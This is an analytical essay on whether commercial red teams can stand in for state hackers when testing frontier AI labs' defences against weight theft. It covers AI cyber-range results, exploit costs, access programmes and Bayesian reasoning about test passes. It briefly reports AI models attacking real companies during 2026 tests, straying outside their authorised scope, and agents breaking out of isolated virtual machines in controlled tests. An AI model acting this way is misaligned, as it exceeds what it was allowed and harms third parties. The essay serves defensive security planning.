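AISI tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck.

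The range had no active defenders, and the models started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the American testing firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive research and protects it with separate networks, dedicated machines for administrators and automated security software. AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached the target in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

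Zero Energy resembles a lab more closely than the first range did, but it still had nobody watching for intruders. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, switched off one of Windows' built-in protections. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, called the result a significant step up but said it did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

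### Astra and what followed

OpenAI had already given Astra its highest rating for cyber capability, "Critical", on 1 September 2026. Astra was the first model to receive it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that, with suitable tools and access, a model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". OpenAI was rating its own product, although a company has little to gain from a rating that obliges it to add safeguards. AISI's later result on Zero Energy gives the rating some support.

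In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported figures that come closer to a price per exploit. In one run, the company's cyber model found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, excluding the cost of the staff who built the system. Each flaw lets someone who already has limited access to a machine gain more control of it. None gives a way in from the internet, but an intruder who had already reached a lab's Linux servers could use them.

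The following day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. OpenAI also used it on its own infrastructure, including the systems that train its models. In controlled tests, its agents combined several flaws to break out of isolated virtual machines and take over the computers running them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). For most testers, the practical way past such a barrier used to be an assumed breach. A team with this model might be able to break through the barrier itself, which would show the lab which flaws to fix.

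When exploits are cheap, testers also lose less by reporting a zero-day. If an exploit cost $1,270, or even ten times that, a firm could use it once, include it in the report and look for another.

### Cheaper labour and longer tests

AI may also let testers monitor a lab for longer. At $18.21 an hour, running the cheap version of ARTEMIS continuously would cost about $160,000 a year, compared with $520,000 for one human tester at the assumed price. The agent would be at least as likely as that tester to be working when the lab makes a brief mistake, and it would also work weekends.

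Someone would have to weed out the agent's false reports. The lab would also have to trust it to stay within the rules of engagement, and there is reason to worry about that because models attacked real companies during tests in 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the authorised scope. Help Net Security reported that in one evaluation it left an off-limits service alone in 99.93% of tests without safety instructions and 100% with them. At the 99.93% rate, an agent with 1,000 independent chances to stray in a year would still have about a 50% chance of breaking the rules at least once. A human would therefore need to approve its riskier actions, which would cost money and slow it down.

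### Who gets the strongest models

Many testers can't use the models that produced these results. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners through the Project Glasswing programme, partly because the model was so good at developing exploits, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Its successor, Mythos 5, was also invitation-only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

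OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a tiered programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted users models that refuse fewer requests. Users at higher tiers accept more identity checks, monitoring and legal commitments. SpecterOps joined in April 2026, alongside companies such as Nvidia, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. It said it was chosen for its experience of imitating attackers, including work for OpenAI (SpecterOps, 2026). In June it joined a partner programme called Daybreak and said it would use OpenAI's models to work out which routes through a client's network are most dangerous and to study attackers' tools (SpecterOps, 2026).

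At least one commercial red team that has worked for an AI lab therefore has privileged access. But GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for offensive testing. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that researchers in Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier, complained that the tier's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use unrestricted models.

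| User | What the user can get | What remains restricted |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Mainline models, including Astra, for finding and fixing flaws | Help with exploits |
| Vetted defender | Models that refuse fewer requests | The most permissive offensive models |
| Selected offensive tester | GPT-6 Cyber | High-risk requests, and work outside the authorised scope |
| Glasswing partner | Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive work | Use outside the programme |

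OpenAI warned that the safeguards in the public version of Astra might flag legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop the task, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If a firm lacks special access, its agent could stop halfway through a test.

An outside red team that attacks Anthropic's network with OpenAI's model may send OpenAI, a competitor, a detailed account of Anthropic's weaknesses. Daybreak customers can stop OpenAI from training on their data, but OpenAI still monitors use for signs of abuse. A lab could require testers to use its own model, though a rival's model might find different flaws.

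The testers could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own servers. This is close to what DSIT's interviewees hoped for in 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If the same delay applied to Astra, released in September, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

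### States gain too

States can use the same open-weight models, and nobody can enforce safeguards on a copy running in a government's own data centre. They can also buy access under a false name, or steal a lab's most capable cyber model. Friendly governments can get access openly. OpenAI planned to extend its trusted-access programme to government users, including those with national security missions. It also thought advanced cyber models would "almost certainly" become available worldwide.

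Google has seen state groups and criminals adopt AI, including systems in which several agents work together, across more of their operations, as Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. Booz Allen is a defence contractor and uses the report to argue for more investment in AI attack and defence, so its reading of the threat deserves some caution.

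The gap can narrow even if AI helps both sides. If AI raised a state's chance of success from 80% to 90%, and a commercial red team's from 30% to 60%, the gap would fall from 50 percentage points to 30. This seems plausible for exploits, because a state that already has 50 exploits gains less from another one than a red team with none gains from its first.

The gap could also widen. If safeguards held the testers to 40% while an unrestricted model raised the state to 95%, the gap would grow to 55 percentage points. States may benefit most from AI in work that testers do little of, such as reading stolen data. A model that could search millions of messages for an engineer's password would help a contractor like i-Soon more than another exploit would.

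### What happens to stockpiles

Faster discovery also helps the people who fix software. If they find and patch the flaws a state has been saving, the state loses an advantage even if the testers gain nothing.

Ablon and Bogart estimate that, before AI, outsiders found about 5.7% of a stockpile's flaws in a typical year. Nobody has published a comparable figure for 2026. The table shows what would happen to 50 exploits at that rate and at two higher, made-up rates. It assumes that each flaw is equally likely to be found and that the software's maker patches it as soon as it is found.

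| Flaws found each year | Left after one year | Left after three years | Left after five years | New exploits needed each year to keep 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 47 | 42 | 37 | 3 |
| 20% | 40 | 26 | 16 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 6 | 2 | 25 |

At 50% a year, a state could no longer rely on exploits it had saved for a long operation. It would need a steady supply of new ones, and a commercial team with a good model would be in a similar position. Success would depend less on stockpiles than it does now and more on current access to models, computers and skilled people.

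But cheaper discovery also makes exploits cheaper to replace. At $1,270 each, 25 new exploits would cost about $32,000 a year, slightly more than Ablon and Bogart's estimate for a single exploit. The true cost would be higher, because the Linux figure covers one type of flaw in one open-source program. Even at ten times the price, a state could easily afford the replacements as long as there were flaws left to find.

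Plenty of vulnerabilities seem to be left to find, at least for now. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, even though several generations of AI models had already searched it. A state with a better model or more computers than the defenders could therefore keep finding flaws they had missed. How much defenders gain depends on how far their searches overlap with the state's, which they can't measure because only the state knows what it has found.

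Patching is also slower than discovery. Anthropic sent its most severe findings to human experts before reporting them, to avoid flooding the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. If a patch takes three months, attackers can exploit the flaw throughout that time, and the published patch then shows them where the flaw was. A lab that installs updates within a day would benefit much more from faster discovery than one that takes a month.

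The makers of the edge devices that states often attack can use AI to search their own code for vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, used AI to help find 75 security problems across more than 130 products, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking*. If other makers do the same, a lab's remote-access gateway could become harder to attack, though old devices that no longer receive updates would become easier to attack.

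### What a model can't supply

Using an AI model doesn't change whose permission testers need for an attack. Even if their agent finds a flaw in a supplier's server in ten minutes, they can't legally exploit the flaw without the supplier's permission.

AI also can't intercept traffic on an undersea cable or compel an email provider to hand over an engineer's messages. It can help testers analyse a recording of the lab's own traffic or search a mailbox the lab has given them, which improves their simulations of that access. But a state can use AI to analyse real intercepts, so AI may make the state's existing access more valuable.

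Models may make it slightly easier for testers to imitate a particular state's hackers. For example, a model could help turn a long investigation report into a test plan in an afternoon, which could remove some of the delay between a report and a test. This would not help testers imitate operations that no security firm has discovered.

Robby Winchester of SpecterOps argued in CyberWire's *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026) that easier initial access doesn't make every later step easy. A lab can still limit what each account can reach and how fast data can leave. These limits don't depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will use, so they remain useful even if testers and states can both find a new flaw every week.

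### Measuring the change

AI has probably narrowed the gap in exploits for the few firms with access to the best models. For the other parts of the gap, the evidence is thinner or the outcome depends on something other than AI.

| Part of the gap | Likely effect of AI | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Narrower for firms with the best models | How often commercial testers find and use a new flaw in a client's products |
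| Labour | Narrower for searching and analysis | Weaknesses found per dollar, with and without a model, on the same network |
| Waiting for mistakes | Narrower | The share of deliberately planted, short-lived mistakes that an agent catches in a year |
| Staying hidden | Unknown | Attacks on networks with human defenders who don't expect them |
| Knowledge of the adversary | Slightly narrower | Whether test plans contain methods that investigators later find in real attacks |
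| Legal freedom | None | A change in law or in suppliers' contracts |
| Interception and compelled access | None, or wider | Governments' own records, which are mostly secret |

Staying hidden is the most useful of these to test next, because a state that wants weights has to move a very large file without anyone stopping it. AISI has said it plans ranges with active defences. A lab could run a similar experiment on a copy of its own network, with its usual defenders on duty and a dummy file the size of its weights. One red team would attack using the best model it could get, and an equally skilled team would attack without it. If the first team reached the file more often but also set off three times as many alarms, AI would have helped it reach the file without bringing it much closer to a state's ability to stay hidden.

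Such an experiment would show how much AI helps testers. Finding out whether the gap had narrowed would require a government's own hackers to attack the same network with their usual tools, before and after adopting AI. An agency could do this privately and tell the lab only whether its hackers had done better than the commercial team. Nobody has published such a comparison.

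## What a test by a weaker attacker proves about an AI lab

A lab that passes a test by a commercial red team doesn't know how much better a government's hackers would have done unless someone has directly compared the two groups. The value of the result depends on which attackers the lab says it can stop.

### Which attackers the labs name

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 safeguards, which the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, partly to prevent theft of the weights. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic had planned to check whether this security was "highly protected against non-state attackers". The standard covered activists, criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, but it covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques.

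In the month it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state from the attackers the standard had to stop. Previously, the footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that people were more likely to misuse a dangerous model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it. A lab could therefore have met the standard even if a foreign government could get the weights by bribing one of the lab's engineers.

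Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to delay its own work if necessary, broadly when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors have strong protections.

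SL4 looks low for the second kind of model. Anthropic wants even groups backed by top-tier states to gain little from stealing it. RAND's SL4 is meant to stop most of those states' standard operations, while SL5 is meant for their top-priority ones. A model that could do a whole lab's research would probably be a top priority. But Anthropic says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who haven't joined an industry-wide safety regime, so it might ask for more than SL4 later.

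In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it hopes its current measures will keep it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it can't assure any specific level of protection against future attackers. "Most attackers" is an awkward standard to test because most attackers are probably amateurs, so a lab could stop 99% of attackers and still lose its weights to one of the rest.

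Anthropic aims to finish a large programme of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research as early as the start of that year. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the security programme could be finished too late.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also recommended that the whole field adopt SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 was less specific about attackers. It required stronger security for more capable models but did not tie that requirement to RAND's levels.

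None of these documents claims SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives an outside estimate that frontier AI companies are at roughly SL3, which is enough to disrupt criminals and insiders but not attackers with greater resources. Outsiders can't easily check this because labs keep many of their defences secret, for good reason.

### SpecterOps at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) is one of the few public accounts of a named firm attacking a named lab. OpenAI wrote that SpecterOps was carrying out continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. This work covers more than a penetration test of one website, and it avoids some of the limits of a short contract. OpenAI also raised its maximum bug bounty from $20,000 to $100,000.

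The post doesn't say which attackers the exercise was meant to imitate, whether the testers tried to reach the weights, what access they started with, or whether the defenders knew about the exercise. It also gives no results. These omissions may be sensible, because a published list of failed attacks would help a real intruder choose a different attack. But a reader can conclude only that OpenAI pays a capable firm to look for weaknesses.

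In the same post, OpenAI said that SpecterOps was also helping to produce training material for its models. SpecterOps is now building OpenAI's models into its own services and technology too, so it has more to lose from a quarrel with the client it tests. It might still report a serious flaw as frankly as before, and a firm that knows the systems well may find more flaws.

Anthropic's plans from October 2024 were more detailed about the attacks to simulate. Anthropic intended to work with a range of outside red teams and penetration testers, and to simulate insider threats and attacks through software suppliers. It described these plans as non-binding.

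A lab's public statements about "red-teaming" may also refer to tests of its models' safeguards rather than its defenses against theft. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had achieved its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming". Its automated system had looked for ways to trick the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons, and it matched or beat the best human submissions in all 24 comparisons from a bounty competition. That result is useful, but it doesn't show how hard the model weights are to steal.

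### What commercial teams can simulate

Gekker and colleagues judge that commercial red-teaming that simulates OC3 attackers and some OC4 ones is "generally available, although often expensive", but that no such service can fully simulate OC5 attackers. These are expert judgements, and the paper cites no trial for either, though both fit the differences between firms and states in access, labour and legal freedom.

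The paper recommends writing detailed specifications for top-tier red teams, which could bring Irregular more work. Two of the paper's authors, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded the firm and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop used to rank the paper's priorities. The specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

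RAND, which employed several of the authors, tried to offset this with an independent review. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the disclosure beforehand. RAND asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is a real safeguard, but reviewers can only check how a workshop was scored, not find out what conclusions a different workshop design would have produced.

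Irregular's commercial interest gives little reason to doubt the judgement about OC5. The firm gains if labs think ordinary tests are inadequate, but it would probably gain more by advertising that its own team could already imitate a top state's hackers.

### The argument against relying on a pass

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A test shows resistance only to attackers who are no stronger than the testers.
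2. Commercial testers are weaker than an OC5 operation.
3. Therefore, a pass against commercial testers doesn't show that a lab has reached SL5.

The best objection to the first premise is that some defences work equally well against weak and strong attackers. Suppose a lab uses a separate hardware device to limit how much data can leave its weight servers each day. It gives testers full control of one server, and they still can't exceed the limit. A state that controlled the same server would face the same limit, unless it could also break the device. The test therefore provides some evidence about much stronger attackers.

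It would be different if the testers had failed because they couldn't find a flaw in the lab's remote-access gateway. A better team, or the same team with another month, might have found one. So the first premise is too strong, but it is close to right for defences that depend on the attacker not finding something. A test report should explain what stopped each attack, because that affects how far the result applies to a state attacker.

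The second premise treats strength as a single quantity, but an attacker can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, commercial testers who have the source code for the lab's software might be better than a state at finding flaws in it.

This objection shows that commercial testers can be better than a state at some parts of an attack, but a state can choose the methods it is best at. A state that can read an engineer's messages or compromise a supplier doesn't need to match the testers at reading the lab's code. The second premise therefore holds if it means that a state is better than the testers at one or more methods that could get it the weights.

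The most serious objection to the conclusion is that no test could meet its standard. If the NSA attacked a lab and failed, it might have been unlucky, or it might have succeeded a month later. RAND words SL5 cautiously, requiring only a plausible claim of security. Passing a commercial red team's test might help support that claim, alongside a review of the security design.

Passing a test by a weaker attacker doesn't by itself establish that a lab meets SL5, but it can still raise the probability that the lab could resist a state, sometimes by a lot.

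### How much a pass should change the odds

In a hypothetical group of 100 labs, ten could resist a top state's hackers and 90 could not. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Each lab hires a commercial red team, and the ten resistant labs all pass.

Suppose ten of 100 labs are resistant, and all ten pass the test. If half of the 90 vulnerable labs also pass, there are 55 passes, and a lab that passed has about an 18% chance of being resistant, up from 10% before the test. If the testers are better and only a tenth of the vulnerable labs pass, there are 19 passes, and the chance rises to about 53%.

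The table gives the chance of resistance after a pass for other starting points.

| Chance of resistance before the test | If 90% of vulnerable labs pass | If 50% pass | If 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |

Two people can reasonably disagree about a lab after seeing the same pass. In the middle column, an executive who started at 50% would end at 67%, while a sceptic who started at 1% would end at 2%. Publishing the pass won't settle their disagreement, because most of it comes from what they thought before the test.

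The lab can influence which column applies. Gekker and colleagues write that organisations often give red teams too few resources or restrict what they may attack. Such a test belongs near the 90% column, and the lab learns almost nothing from it. Gekker and colleagues also call for research into whether organisations that do well in security assessments later have fewer incidents, which would help show how informative the assessments are.

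If a lab passed two independent tests that each miss half of vulnerable labs, the chance that it is secure would rise from 10% to about 31%. The second test adds less if the same people look in the same places, because it is then not independent of the first. Repeating the test also doesn't cover the routes that are closed to commercial testers.

Suppose a state could break into 90 of 100 labs. Ordinary methods would work on 30 of those. Another 50 are vulnerable only through access that a lab could grant its testers, such as an employee's login, and the last ten only in ways that no test covers. A commercial team that always succeeds with ordinary methods would break into the first 30. The other 60 vulnerable labs would pass along with the ten resistant ones, so a lab that passes would have about a 14% chance of being resistant. Repeating the same test wouldn't raise that chance. If the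 labs grant the extra access and the team also breaks into the next 50, the chance rises to 50%.

Even a top state's own hackers would need to fail several times to give strong evidence that a lab can resist them. If the lab started with a 10% chance of being resistant, and a fifth of vulnerable labs survived each attack through luck, one failed attack would raise that chance to about 36%. Three independent failures would raise it to 93%.

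A failed test is easier to interpret. If the weaker testers copy the dummy weights using only methods that a top state also has, the lab can't resist that state either. This remains true until the lab fixes the route, and the testers should then try it again. As example deadlines, Gekker and colleagues give two weeks for urgent fixes and four weeks for other serious ones.

A lab that fails the test doesn't pass just by fixing the route the testers used. They may have stopped looking once they had a route that worked, and the same mistake could exist elsewhere. They may also have noticed flaws that they couldn't exploit in the time available. Gekker and colleagues want test specifications to cover these flaws as well, since a state with more time might exploit them.

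### Granting testers a state's advantages

For tests at OC5 level, Gekker and colleagues propose giving the red team some of what a state would have obtained for itself, such as insider credentials, network access in place of a zero-day, entry to buildings, and full knowledge of the lab's systems. The lab would choose the details using realistic intelligence about its adversaries.

| What the lab grants | What it replaces | What the test can show | What it leaves out |
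|---|---|---|---|
| Insider credentials | Recruiting an employee or stealing a login | How much damage one account can do, and whether anyone notices | Whether a state could recruit someone |
| Network access | A zero-day exploit | Whether the defences behind the broken product hold | Whether the defenders would notice the exploit |
| Entry to a building | Getting past guards and locks | What a person inside could reach or connect to | Hardware that someone altered before delivery |
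| Full design knowledge | Months of reconnaissance, or stolen documents | Whether the defences still work when the attacker understands them | Flaws that the designs don't reveal |

Giving testers an employee's login is a poor way to simulate an insider. An engineer who has worked at a lab for three years knows which colleague approves changes without reading them, and she can give a believable reason when she asks for more access. Testers who borrow her login don't know which colleague that is or what reason would be believable. The lab could instead ask a trusted engineer to play the traitor and follow the testers' instructions. That would be closer to what a state could achieve by recruiting an engineer.

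The number of insider accounts that testers get also affects what a test proves. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's authorisation for access to the weights. Such a rule might stop testers with one account, but testers with two might approve their own request. A lab that grants only one account should say that it tested the rule only against an insider acting alone.

Testing all 15 combinations of four kinds of access in turn, at twelve weeks each, would take about three and a half years. The lab can save most of that time by granting all four at once. If a skilled team still can't reach the weights, it would probably have failed with less access. If it succeeds, the lab can repeat the attack with one kind of access removed each time to find out which ones the team needed.

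Granting access also changes what a failed test means. If testers steal the dummy weights using an administrator's account, they have shown that anyone who controls that account can steal the real ones, but not that a state could get control of it. A lab should take that possibility seriously, because RAND's experts gave an OC5 operation more than an 80% chance of getting an agent hired at a company with basic security. Still, if the lab gives testers every credential it has, it might fail a test that no real attacker could reproduce.

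The test itself creates a risk, because a firm that holds a lab's full designs, working logins and a list of its weaknesses is an attractive target for hackers, as FireEye was. Gekker and colleagues say that specifications should cover how to share such information safely. The lab could let testers read the designs only on its own machines, although this slows their work.

Gekker and colleagues also point out that people with OC5-level expertise are scarce, and granting testers access does not supply them. These four kinds of access do not provide a state's intercepted communications either, or permission to attack the lab's suppliers and the layers its cloud provider controls. The lab has to extend the test in other ways or assess those routes from documents. A government agency's test could cover some of them.

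### Matching the test to RAND's levels

RAND's testing list for SL3 already includes part of this proposal, because it gives the outside red team access to the lab's designs and code. Only the SL3 test in the table below is RAND's. The SL4 and SL5 tests are suggestions that combine RAND's descriptions of the attackers with the access Gekker and colleagues propose.

| Level claimed | Attacker to imitate | Suitable test | What a pass is worth |
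|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Ten professionals for several months, or an insider with far fewer resources | RAND's SL3 list | Fairly strong evidence, if the team had enough time and an insider's login |
| SL4 | 100 people for a year, with intercepted communications | The same, plus granted access, samples of the lab's own traffic, and a long stay in the network | Good evidence about the defences tested, weaker evidence about the whole lab |
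| SL5 | 1,000 people for years | All of the above, with several insiders and several footholds at once | Evidence about particular defences only |

A good commercial team can come close to the SL3 attacker. By the earlier figures, a team of five working for twelve weeks has about a quarter of the labour of an OC3 operation, but having the designs and code saves it much of the reconnaissance. If frontier labs are at SL3, commercial red teams can check most of what those labs can currently claim.

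At SL4 the extra access makes up for more of the difference, although someone still has to judge how likely a state is to obtain that access. At SL5 the test is most useful for checking the lab's written security argument. For example, the lab might argue that nobody can copy the weights quickly because one device limits all outgoing data. The testers can spend months attacking that device, which is a better use of their time than imitating 1,000 people.

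### What a lab could truthfully say

Labs and policymakers need a shared understanding of how security measures translate into actual security, which is one reason RAND wrote its 2024 report. "We passed an independent red-team test" doesn't provide one. After a test with granted access, a lab could publish something like this:

> Between 1 March and 31 August 2027, eight testers from an outside firm spent four person-years trying to copy a dummy file as large as our model's weights. We gave them our designs and source code, two engineers' accounts, an administrator's account on our remote-access gateway, and entry to our main office. They made five attempts and did not obtain the file. Our defenders, who did not know about the test, detected three attempts, and the limit on outgoing data stopped the other two. The testers did not attack our suppliers, our employees' homes or our cloud provider's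 internal systems, and they had no intercepted communications. We believe that an attacker with similar skill, access and time would probably have failed to steal the weights during this period. We do not claim that a top-priority operation by a leading state would have failed.

A reader could use these details to estimate how many vulnerable labs would have passed the same test. The two undetected attempts also show that the lab was relying on its data limit when its monitoring failed. Any lab that doesn't want to reveal that much could give the full version to a regulator and publish a shorter one that still says what access the testers had and which attack routes the test left out.

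The testers should sign the statement too, and ideally they should be able to afford to lose the client. When Anthropic chooses outside reviewers for its reports on model risks, it avoids teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Those reviewers read about the company's security and don't test it, but the same rule would be sensible for a red team. Gekker and colleagues suggest changing assessors regularly and separating auditing from advice. A lab that did both would lose some of a long-term tester's knowledge of its systems, so it might keep its usual firm for everyday attacks and hire another for the test it publishes.

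The dates in the statement matter because the result goes out of date. If the lab copied its weights to a new data centre in September, the testers would have to attack the new site before the lab could make the same claim about it.
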